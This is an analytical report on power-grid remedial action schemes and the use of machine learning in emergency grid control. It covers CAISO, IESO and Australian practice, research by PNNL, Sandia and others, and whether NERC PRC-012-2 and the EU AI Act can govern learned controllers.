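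Planners still have to weigh the risk of relying on a scheme against the risk of going without one. If Sydney can't import enough power on a hot evening, operators may have to disconnect customers even though every line is working. A small chance of a serious failure may be preferable to a likely shortage. That is a good reason to use a scheme while a line is being built, but a weaker reason to cancel the line.

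### Limits on reliance

In its planning studies, CAISO has long limited the net generation that a scheme may trip to 1,150 MW for a single contingency and 1,400 MW for a double contingency. The lower limit matches the output of one unit at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, a loss the grid already has to withstand. The higher limit is related to the reserves that CAISO has historically had to carry.

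These limits restrict how much new transmission a scheme can replace. Suppose a large plant exports over two lines that can each carry 1,500 MW. A scheme that could trip 1,500 MW would let the plant export 3,000 MW, but under the single-contingency limit it can export only 2,650 MW without another line.

A limit on tripped generation would do little to restrain a scheme like Waratah, because the battery replaces the power that the paired generators stop producing. To limit complexity, CAISO's guidelines have also advised that a scheme should generally respond to no more than six contingencies and monitor no more than four elements or variables, whereas Waratah monitors 36 lines.

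Ontario's grid operator, IESO, has long restricted when planners may rely on Type I schemes, the northeastern class whose failure could do significant harm outside the local area. Under its planning criteria, when all lines are in service, planners may rely on such a scheme for ordinary design contingencies only during the transition to new transmission.

EnergyCo says Waratah's role is also temporary, supporting the grid until the Hunter line opens. But the payment schedule includes about A$246 million for the battery and paired generators after June 2028, when the line may already be running. Much of the contract is confidential, so it is unclear whether customers could stop paying early.

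New lines don't always remove the need for remedial action schemes. AEMO's *Appendix 5. Network Investments* (2024) describes Project EnergyConnect, a new link between New South Wales and South Australia that includes a special protection scheme to manage the loss of either of South Australia's alternating-current connections. AEMO makes the release of the link's full capacity conditional on good test results. One of its Queensland options adds a scheme to a new 500 kV line to raise the transfer limit, which means operators would begin using the line's reserve margin as soon as it opens.

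### Connecting large customers and generators sooner

In 2026 slides, Levitt and colleagues propose using remedial action schemes to connect data centres and other large customers before new lines are ready. In their example, a 1,000 MW customer served by two 500 MW lines could use its full supply immediately instead of being held to 500 MW.

The inconvenience to the customer depends greatly on the number of lines. If each line fails twice a year, a customer with two lines loses half its supply about four times a year. With three lines, the scheme has to be armed only while one is out for maintenance. If maintenance takes six weeks a year, the customer is cut off about once every two years. Many data centres could probably accept that, especially if they have their own generators or can move computing work to another site.

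A customer that has agreed to be disconnected may not count towards the 75 MW limit that TPL-001 sets on disconnecting customers for certain contingencies, because NERC's definition of the load that counts leaves out interruptible load. Leaving it out is reasonable if the customer understands the agreement and bears the consequences. But if the lines also supply a town, a failure of the scheme could black out people who never agreed to that risk. Planners also have to check the effect of suddenly losing the demand, particularly if one fault would trigger schemes at several data centres.

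The main proposal for generators in Australia is to build more schemes like Waratah. AEMO invited alternatives to new lines in its 2025 options document. In response, the Clean Energy Council, which represents the renewable energy industry, recommended batteries near cities that would free up capacity on as many lines as possible. It suggested spreading a scheme over several batteries, or using an existing battery such as Waratah for more schemes.

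Spreading a scheme over several sites would reduce the power lost if a transformer failed. With seven 100 MW batteries, losing one would remove 100 MW instead of 350 MW, although a shared controller could still disable them all. Using one battery for several schemes saves money, but a bushfire could trigger two of them when the battery has only enough power for one. Two schemes that trip the same generator have the same problem. Planners would have to reserve a separate share of the battery's power for each scheme, or show that no credible event could trigger both.

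## Machine learning inside emergency control schemes

As schemes cover more contingencies and power flows become less predictable, engineers must calculate more settings and revisit them more often. Researchers have tried to use machine learning for part of this work, in which a program fits its decision rule to examples instead of following one that engineers wrote. Machine learning can be used at three points in a scheme, with some conventional logic remaining around each.

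| Where learning enters | What the model learns | Typical training data | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fault | The arming level for present conditions | Simulations at rising power flows, up to the point where the grid fails | The trigger, the tripping formula and the choice of units |
| Just after a fault | Whether generators will fall out of step | Simulated measurements from the first moments after many faults | The action that follows a warning |
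| When the scheme acts | How much generation or load to trip, and where | Simulated outages with different actions | The trigger and the list of permitted actions |

The data come mostly from simulation because real grids rarely suffer severe faults.

### Learned arming levels for Jim Bridger

From 2017, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with PacifiCorp and Idaho Power on a tool that calculates arming levels for the Jim Bridger scheme. Fan and colleagues began with 17,520 readings, taken over a year, of seven quantities that the existing scheme uses. They picked a sample of operating points that preserved the relationships among these quantities. They then took simulated grids that matched the sampled points and raised the flow on one major path in steps of 20 MW.

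At each step they checked whether voltage recovered after a fault. It had to return above 80% of normal, and at substations serving customers it could not stay below 70% for more than half a second or below 80% for more than two seconds. The highest flow that passed set the limit the model had to predict.

The simulations supplied 100 values for each case, including flows on major paths and the voltage at 37 points on the grid. But with only 116 usable series of cases, the team had almost as many possible inputs as examples, and a model can fit such data well by chance. The team therefore ranked the inputs and discarded the less useful ones. Many of the remaining inputs were still correlated, which makes the individual coefficients unreliable even where the prediction is good. Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, predicted better than a neural network, which Fan and colleagues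 attribute to the shortage of data.

Linear regression also suits the existing controller, whose arming levels are already weighted sums of measurements. Engineers could inspect every new coefficient and leave most of the logic unchanged. But the existing arming levels depend on the state of the series capacitors, which the team could not extract from its simulation software, so the learned coefficients could not simply have replaced the old ones.

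Fan and colleagues plot 12 predictions against simulated values but give no overall error in megawatts. Even if all 12 were close, as many as 22% of predictions for similar cases could be badly wrong, by the calculation used for schemes with clean records. They also do not report how much generation tripping the new levels would have avoided.

The tool appears never to have controlled the real scheme. In September 2018, engineers from the two utilities tried the prototype remotely on a server at the laboratory. Fan and colleagues write that they could not test it in live operation without a second, standalone RAS. PNNL's list of the project's accomplishments includes a patent granted in June 2021 but no field use.

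### Predicting instability after a fault

An event-based scheme can miss a fault that is not on its list. A model that monitors voltages and generator angles after a fault could, in principle, detect that the grid is becoming unstable, whatever the cause. Fixed logic would then trip generators in a set order, because a warning of instability does not by itself determine how many units to trip.

A model needs time to collect grid measurements, and the most severe faults at Jim Bridger would leave it only about 22 milliseconds, little more than one cycle. Such a model would be more useful for instability that develops over half a second or more.

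The classifier must also be accurate. *An Accurate and Fast Start-up Scheme for Power System Real-time Emergency* (2026) warns that starting emergency control wrongly can make the generators less stable. Because most faults are harmless, many of a classifier's alarms could be false even if it raises only one false alarm in 1,000 faults. If one fault in 2,000 threatens stability and the classifier detects every such fault, about two out of three alarms will be false.

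Researchers often report a different measure, the coefficient of determination (R²), which is the share of the variation among cases that a model explains. In 2021 slides, NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, reports an R² of 99.29% for a neural network that uses planned generation and the network's layout to estimate how long a fault can last before the grid becomes unstable (the critical clearing time). If the clearing times in such a dataset had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the model's errors would have a standard deviation of about 8 milliseconds, or half a cycle. That is small for a planning study but more than a third of the 22-millisecond margin at Jim Bridger. R² also does not distinguish estimates that are too long from those that are too short.

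Some projects train models to recognise the type of disturbance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* (2022) describes a scheme that combines a learned classifier with an automatic response. The laboratory tested the scheme on an emulated grid.

### The costs of tripping too little and too much

If a scheme arms too late or trips too few units, the grid may become unstable. If it arms too early or trips too many, the usual result is lost output and the cost of restarting. Suppose one unit too many costs $200,000 and one too few causes a blackout costing $50 million. Two models each choose the number of units in 1,000 operations:

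| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of units | 980 | 900 |
| One unit too many | 10 | 99 |
| One unit too few | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Total cost of errors | $502 million | $69.8 million |

Model A makes a fifth as many errors and costs seven times as much.

The same costs determine when a scheme should trip one more unit. If *p* is the chance that the unit is needed, tripping it is cheaper on average when *p* × $50 million exceeds (1 − *p*) × $0.2 million, which is true when *p* is above 0.4%. A model tuned for accuracy would trip the unit only when *p* exceeded 50%. Using the lower threshold requires probabilities that are reliable at very low values, and confirming that a chance is below 0.4% takes about 750 similar cases in which the extra unit was never needed.

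Tripping more units is not always the cautious choice. If tripping the next unit would take the total loss above 800 MW and cause $5 million of load shedding elsewhere, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 9%.

*KPG193-ext* (2026), a synthetic model of the Korean grid, shows both kinds of harm with a conventional scheme. In the simulations, a short circuit disconnected both circuits of an export line, and the scheme tripped selected generators 150 milliseconds after the fault began. Tripping one fewer generator let the remaining ones fall out of step under all three operating conditions tested. Tripping more kept the remaining generators' angles closer together but lowered the grid's frequency further.

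In *Deep Learning-Based Adaptive Remedial Action Scheme with Security Margin* (2021), Zhao, You and colleagues trained a neural network with a method that penalized some errors more heavily than others. They used a simplified model of the western grid and its WECC-1 scheme, which deliberately splits the interconnection into two islands after the loss of major lines between California and Oregon, leaving one island with too much generation and the other with too little. They kept the trigger and the split fixed, and the network learned to calculate each island's correction from its generation, load and inertia (the stored energy of its rotating machines, which slows changes in frequency).

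For each hour of a simulated year, they searched for the smallest correction that kept frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz. They trained the network on 80% of the hours and tested it on the rest. Any underestimate of this minimum correction would push frequency outside the limits, so they multiplied underestimates by a penalty factor before squaring the errors. A factor of 20 made an underestimate count 400 times as much as an overestimate of the same size.

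| Penalty factor | Average error in the two islands | Cases with frequency inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 3.5% and 3.0% | 58% |
| 2 | 4.7% and 3.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 3.8% and 3.1% | 73% |
| 10 | 8.9% and 5.9% | 92% |
| 20 | 18.4% and 11.4% | 98% |

The network with the largest average errors was by far the safest. It still failed in about 39 of the roughly 1,757 test hours. In those hours other relays might have had to shed load or trip generators, which is less serious than a collapse but is what the scheme was meant to avoid. Raising the penalty factor from 2 to 3 made the results slightly worse, so the penalty alone does not determine how safe a trained network will be.

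A conventional calculation kept frequency within limits in only 34% of cases, but it was a weak baseline because it used averages from four typical conditions and was set to the same bare minimum, without the margin engineers normally add. A fixed formula with a generous margin might have come much closer to the neural network's result. Zhao and colleagues also scaled all loads up or down in proportion and left the tripping of actual generators and customers to later work.

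### Reinforcement learning for emergency control

Zhao and colleagues first had to calculate the right answer for every hour, which reinforcement learning doesn't require. A program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and gradually changes its rule to score higher. For load shedding, the score might fall when voltage stays low and when customers lose power.

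Early results were encouraging but came from small grids. PNNL (2019) reported that its algorithm could cut the number of customers affected in an emergency by 20 to 65%, and presented it as a way to advise operators. Huang (2023), in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, recalls that training an agent for a 39-node test grid took about two days on a laptop. The team then switched to a method that makes random changes to the agent's neural network, simulates many versions in parallel and adjusts the network towards those that score best.

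Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used many processors to train an agent in two days for a synthetic Texas grid of more than 3,000 nodes. The agent read 726 voltages and the demand at 258 substations, and could shed up to 20% of the load at each substation. In *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, they report that it shed 26% less load on average than conventional rules and outperformed them in 99.7% of 56,000 test scenarios.

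The test was demanding in that it covered 280 fault locations and faults of up to 0.4 seconds, while training covered 140 locations and faults of 0.1 seconds. But "outperformed" means a better score, so 99.7% is the share of scenarios in which the agent scored better than the rules, not the share in which the grid stayed within its limits. The rules did at least as well in about 170 scenarios, and an average saving doesn't show how serious those were. Conventional undervoltage relays also usually act on local measurements, so some of the agent's advantage may have come from using data from the whole grid.

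PNNL led a larger project from 2019 to 2022 that used PacifiCorp's models and more than 1,000 snapshots from its control-room system. According to PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the agent responded about 20% faster than current industry practice and cut the generation tripped by 70%. Huang's slides illustrate the source of such a figure with a case study in which the agent tripped one generator producing 300 MW, while out-of-step relays tripped eight producing 1,000 MW. Those relays disconnect generators that are already losing step with the grid, whereas a RAS tries to act before that happens, so the comparison does not show that the agent would trip less generation than the Jim Bridger scheme.

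The project's hybrid design could also switch between the agent and conventional fixed rules depending on grid conditions, and the team tested it on a model of a real grid with about 20,000 nodes. Another safeguard is an action mask, which blocks certain choices. *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection for Power Systems* uses masks based on grid physics to keep the agent from trying unnecessary actions during training. But the agent learns these masks together with its control rule, so an error in training could affect both. A fixed limit on the megawatts tripped would be a more independent safeguard.

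Such agents could be used only where they respond quickly enough. Huang requires a solution in less than five seconds. On a 300-node grid, the team's agent took 0.7 seconds, while a method that repeatedly optimises over a model took 63 seconds. A response time of 0.7 seconds may be fast enough for slow voltage recovery or for advising an operator, but it is too slow for a plant that has to trip a unit within five cycles.

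Wrong choices remain a problem in newer work. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a model that ranks possible actions by predicting how a cascade would develop after each one. On cases held back from training, it ranked the best action first 68% of the time and in the top three 88% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the information about the actions, the model ranked the best action first only 17% of the time, so it was clearly using that information.

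A scheme that acted directly on the ranking would miss the best action in almost a third of cases, though the action it chose might still stop the cascade if it were nearly as good. An operator with a few minutes could simulate the top three actions and reject any that failed, but the best action would not be among them in 12% of cases.

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes an agent further removed from emergency tripping. The agent is designed to keep lines within their ratings, even after the loss of any one element, and to damp oscillations faster. Because it can act before a limit is exceeded, it has more time than a RAS and is closer to an automated operator.

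### What has reached a real grid

None of these projects reports a learned controller in service on a real grid. Their most realistic tests were:

| Work | Most realistic test reported |
|---|---|
| PNNL's arming levels for Jim Bridger | Utility engineers tried a prototype on a laboratory server |
| PNNL's reinforcement learning with PacifiCorp | Simulations with the company's models and control-room data |
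| Sandia's learned classifier | An emulated grid with a real-time simulator |
| Zhao and colleagues' version of WECC-1 | Simulations on a simplified western grid |
| Huang and colleagues' load shedding | Simulations on a synthetic Texas grid |

None reports a parallel run with operators either, like the six-month run of Idaho Power's conventional replacement. PNNL's project with PacifiCorp came closest, because the team connected its software to a commercial monitoring tool and tested it on control-room data. The project ended in November 2022, and its final report lists no follow-on funding. Utilities may have tried other learned controllers without publishing the results.

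## How far the practice can be applied to learned controllers

The learned controllers described so far ran on simulators and emulated grids, so they did not need approval for service. An owner arming one on the North American grid would probably have to take it through PRC-012-2, whose requirements and checklists do not mention machine learning. This omission may not matter, but the procedure relies on several features of conventional schemes that a learned controller may lack.

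### The argument for PRC-012-2 as a template

Engineers trust a conventional scheme because they study it, show the results to an outside reviewer, test the installed equipment and keep checking it in service. It seems these steps would work equally well whether an engineer wrote the decision rule or a program fitted it to data.

The argument relies on six premises about conventional schemes:

- Engineers list the triggering conditions in advance.
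- The possible actions are few and limited in size.
- The scheme behaves the same way from one review to the next.
- Engineers can list the component failures that matter.
- Tests exercise the logic.
- Reviewers can read the logic.

Suppose the plant with two 1,000 MW lines has ten 200 MW units, and its owner replaces the arming table with a neural network. The network takes 100 measurements from around the grid and outputs how many units to trip if a line opens. Relays and breaker contacts still detect the open line by fixed logic. The owner hopes the network will trip fewer units than the table, whose settings must cover the worst case for any condition that is not among its inputs.

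### Whether the controller is a RAS

Under NERC's definition, a RAS detects "predetermined System conditions" and corrects them automatically. The example controller fits this definition because its owner decided in advance that it would act on the loss of either line, and only the size of its response is learned.

It is less clear whether the triggering conditions are predetermined if a second network replaces the relays and judges from voltages and generator angles whether the grid is becoming unstable. The owner has still chosen instability as the condition to detect, but nobody has written down which measurements amount to instability, the way an engineer does when setting a relay to act below 90% voltage. If the owner freezes the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the set of measurements that will trigger it is fixed in advance, even though nobody can fully describe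 that set. If the network keeps learning in service, those measurements change after approval, and it is hard to call them predetermined.

Reviewers should probably read the word broadly. Under a narrow reading, PRC-012-2 would not cover the least predictable controllers, and nobody would have to review them, much as the San Onofre scheme went unreviewed before the 2011 blackout. A tool that only advises an operator is outside the definition under either reading, because NERC excludes sequences that an operator starts.

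### Conditions outside the studies

Engineers can list the outages that trigger the example controller, but they cannot list every combination of 100 measurements. Some inputs to a conventional controller will also be combinations that nobody studied, but its formula limits how it can respond to them. If an arming level is a weighted sum of measurements, its value halfway between two studied conditions is the average of the values at those two. A neural network is not limited in this way, so it could correctly trip one unit at 1,200 MW and two at 1,400 MW, yet trip none at 1,300 MW.

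The owner could arm the controller only under studied conditions. A separate program with fixed logic would compare the present measurements with the simulated cases and disarm the controller if they were too different. The program would have to compare the measurements in combination, not just check each against its own range, because the simulations might include exports of up to 1,800 MW and city voltages down to 95% of normal, but never both in the same case.

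The objection is that such a program would disarm the controller in unusual grid states, which may be when operators need it most. They would have to cut exports to 1,000 MW or switch back to the old table, and they might not have time. In 2011 the Southwest grid took only minutes to go from a normal state to one that planners had probably never studied.

The studied conditions may also cover too little of the year. In the Jim Bridger project, 116 of the 365 representative operating points produced cases ready for dynamic simulation. If each point represented an equal share of the year, a controller confined to those 116 would be armed only about a third of the time.

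### A limit on the megawatts tripped

The premise that actions are few and limited applies best to learned controllers. Whatever it computes, the neural network can open only the breakers connected to its outputs. The owner can also put a fixed limiter between the network and the breakers to cap the generation tripped at 800 MW, the most the grid can lose at once without load shedding elsewhere. With equal units at full output, the controller then has five possible actions, from tripping no units to tripping four. Planners can simulate all five for each outage and grid condition without knowing anything about the neural network.

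The limiter has to add up trips over time, or the controller could trip 800 MW and then another 800 MW a second later. The bigger problem is that the limiter doesn't prevent the controller from tripping too little. If a line opens at 1,400 MW and the controller trips one unit instead of two, the remaining line carries 1,200 MW. The owner could use the old table to set a minimum, but the controller would then have to trip at least as many units as before, which removes the reason for using it.

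### Frozen parameters and retraining

The neural network will behave the same way between reviews if its owner freezes the parameters. Freezing also helps after a disturbance, because engineers can feed the recorded measurements back into the neural network and find out which of them changed its decision.

But the grid keeps changing. If a power station near the receiving city closes, the frozen network will keep using relationships from simulations in which that station was running. A fixed table also goes out of date, but planners can correct the affected rows without changing the others. Retraining the network, however, can change its response to any condition, including those it used to handle correctly.

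That is a good reason to treat retraining as a functional modification, which needs a new review, but the wording of PRC-012-2 only partly supports this. NERC counts changes to logic "beyond correcting existing errors" as functional modifications, so an owner that retrained the network after a wrong operation could call the change a correction. If the network calculated only an arming level, the owner could cite the exemption for changes to that level. Either argument would let the owner put a new set of parameters into service without review.

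The objection to reviewing every retrained version is that it causes delay. An owner that retrained monthly would have about four versions under review at once if each review took the full four months. The coordinator could work faster if the owner ran the old and new versions on the same cases and reported every difference. If the versions disagreed on 300 cases out of 10,000, planners could concentrate on those 300, although they would still miss errors that both versions shared. Most plants would probably need retraining only once a year or after a major grid change, which would make a full review manageable.

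### Wrong decisions without a faulty component

It is fairly easy to examine how a learned controller responds to hardware failures. The owner can list its sensors, channels and batteries as usual. If it has 100 inputs and each can fail by reading high, reading low or freezing, there are 300 single sensor failures. A computer can quickly run the controller on all of them under thousands of grid conditions, and planners need to simulate the grid only where a failure changes the number of units tripped.

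The harder case is a learned controller that makes a wrong decision while every component works. PRC-012-2's tests cover the malfunction or failure of a component, but it is unclear whether they cover a bad decision by a program that is running correctly. The owner's analysis after each operation has a similar gap. It has to establish whether the scheme "responded as designed", so a neural network that tripped too few units might pass because it did what its training led it to do.

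If reviewers leave out a neural network's wrong decisions, they ignore the main new risk. If they treat the network as a component that can fail, they have to assume that it may trip nothing when a line opens. A duplicate with the same parameters would make the same mistake. Training a second network separately would help less than it seems to if both learned from the same grid model.

Independent fixed logic could serve as a backup. For a thermal overload, it could wait a few seconds after the outage, measure the flow on the remaining line and trip more units if the flow was still above 1,000 MW. The learned controller could then trip fewer units without leaving the line overloaded for long. For angular instability, there may be no time to wait. The fixed logic would have to act at the same time as the learned controller, and if the scheme always took the larger of the two actions, the plant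 would trip at least as many units as under the old table.

### Testing and reading the network

NERC expects a functional test to use known grid states and expected results, and a neural network with frozen weights can be tested this way. When the logic is a table, engineers can see which row each test case uses and which rows remain untested. A neural network uses much of the same arithmetic for very different cases, so an owner could argue that one case had tested the whole logic segment, even though it would reveal almost nothing about how the network handles the others.

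The owner can run many more cases. If the network decides correctly in all 3,000 randomly chosen cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it is wrong in no more than about 0.1% of cases drawn the same way. Showing an error rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million cases. The network would run quickly, but engineers would need simulations to work out the right answers. At one minute per case, one processor would take about two days to simulate 3,000 cases and nearly six years to simulate 3 million. Using 1,000 processors would cut the six years to about two days.

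Computing power is a smaller obstacle than errors in the grid model. If the same model produces the training data and the expected test results, a wrong line rating will affect both, and the controller will pass the test despite the error.

The coordinator also has to verify that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". A reviewer can do this for a short arming table by reading it. Nobody is likely to read every coefficient in a large conventional scheme such as Jim Bridger's, whose eight main tables have room for about two million. But engineers can look up the coefficients for a particular outage and grid state, and an error in one entry doesn't affect the others. Changing one parameter of a neural network can alter its decisions in many unrelated conditions.

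An owner could reduce the network's inputs and list its decisions in a table. Three inputs with 20 levels each give 8,000 rows, which planners could check by computer and a reviewer could sample. Ten such inputs give about 10 trillion rows. Cutting the inputs to three would also discard much of the information that made the network attractive.

Reviewers could check properties of the neural network, such as whether higher exports ever lead to fewer trips when nothing else changes. If the network is small enough, software can sometimes prove such a property for every input in a stated range, but the proof would not reveal a wrong line rating.

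### The controller's Attachment 1 file

Suppose the owner freezes the neural network, adds the 800 MW limiter and installs two identical controllers, but provides no independent backup. Losing a line can make the plant's generators fall out of step, so the scheme has to act at once. The table rates this design against the items in Attachment 1 for a new scheme. The ratings are inferences from the attachment's wording, since no coordinator appears to have published a review of a learned RAS.

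| Attachment 1 item | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and drawings | Answerable | The equipment is conventional |
| Functions of the scheme | Answerable | It trips up to four units when a line opens |
| Corrective action plan | Not applicable | The scheme is new |
| Data for the coordinator's database | Answerable | The entry needs only a general description |
| Contingencies and grid conditions | With new evidence | The owner has to define the range of conditions that the training covered |
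| Actions in response to a disturbance | With new evidence | The five actions are known, but only running the network shows which it will choose |
| Summary of studies | With new evidence | The owner has to describe the training and test cases, including failures |
| Future grid plans | Answerable | The owner can list the changes that would require retraining |
| Case for limited impact, if claimed | Answerable | Planners can simulate all five actions |
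| Effect of inadvertent operation | Answerable | Planners can simulate a false trip of 800 MW |
| Interactions with other schemes | With new evidence | Planners have to test neighbouring schemes against all five actions |
| Other affected coordinators | Answerable | This depends on location and electrical effects |
| Equipment used | Answerable | The owner can list it as usual |
| Detection logic, settings and parameters | Unanswerable for the network | The owner can supply the parameters, but a reviewer cannot judge them by reading |
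| Devices with several functions | Answerable | The usual maintenance rules apply |
| Effect of a single component failure | Unanswerable if the network counts as a component | Both controllers could make the same wrong decision |
| Functional testing process | With new evidence | The owner has to justify the number and choice of cases |

Many validation questions are easy to answer because the scheme has a fixed trigger and a limiter. If a neural network also controlled when the scheme acts, it could trip 800 MW when no line had opened, and the owner would need evidence of how often that might happen.

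The two unanswerable items, the settings and the single-failure item, are among the most important in the file. An owner could supply the settings by attaching the network's parameters, but a coordinator that approved them would be relying entirely on test results. Independent backup logic would make the single-failure item answerable for an overload that leaves several seconds to act, but not for this plant without giving up the expected savings.

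### What grid organisations say about AI in operations

Grid organisations have mostly discussed machine learning as a way to help operators, who would still make the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators insights and recommendations in real time. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, summarises the US cybersecurity agency's principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The uses it lists are analysing data, finding faulty equipment, planning maintenance and helping operators decide faster, and do not include tripping generators.

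PNNL (2024), which had already developed learned emergency controls, described a future in which machine learning could become a "trusted partner" for operators. PJM, which runs the largest US regional grid, expected in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* classes the early detection of slow voltage instability as an emerging application.

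These positions neither support nor oppose a controller that trips generators by itself. No revision of PRC-012-2 appears to be planned, so an owner that proposed such a controller would be subject to the current version.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. Those duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

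McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could install a learned controller in mid-2027 and run it for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption also gives the company a reason to avoid retraining, or to argue that retraining does not change the design.

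The amended law defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them. A controller whose failure could black out a city would probably qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower and require the system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Keeping a line from overheating fits that description. Keeping generators in step is less certain to fit, because the main harm may be the loss of supply. The government must also have designated the company as critical, so the same controller could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

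The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes no electricity example of a controller that trips generation. It classes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but not one that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads. The difference between these two is small, and the final guidelines may draw the line elsewhere. The Commission has said it will adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

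Under the draft guidelines, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an owner might avoid the high-risk class by adding fixed backup logic. This resembles the limited impact class in North America, where an owner avoids the single-component tests if the grid can survive the scheme's failure. The draft rule is sensible if the backup is fast enough, but someone has to check its speed.

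### Whether existing rules are enough

The European Parliament and Council want requirements specific to AI because AI systems bring risks of their own, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. Unlike PRC-012-2, the AI Act therefore sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data.

The two bodies also accept that industry-specific rules can take the place of the AI Act's direct requirements. For machinery, they have removed most of those requirements and told the European Commission to put equivalent ones into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission goes further for some grid software, leaving demand forecasting out of the high-risk class, reasoning that other systems handle the core safety functions.

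PRC-012-2 may already be enough for learned controllers, though this is an inference from its text. The duties it imposes do not depend on the technology, and the coordinator can withhold approval until it is satisfied. A demanding coordinator could ask for everything marked "with new evidence" in the table and insist on an independent backup.

PRC-012-2 does not require a coordinator to review a learned controller strictly. An owner could file the controller's parameters as settings, test it on a handful of cases, and later describe retraining as correcting an error. A coordinator could accept all of this without clearly breaking the standard.

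European law has a different weakness in that the supplier of a grid controller would assess its own compliance. Among the uses the law lists alongside electricity supply, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems. North America already has an independent reviewer. NERC could follow the European approach to machinery and add a few requirements to PRC-012-2, starting with rules that retraining is a functional modification and that a wrong decision by the neural network counts as a component failure.
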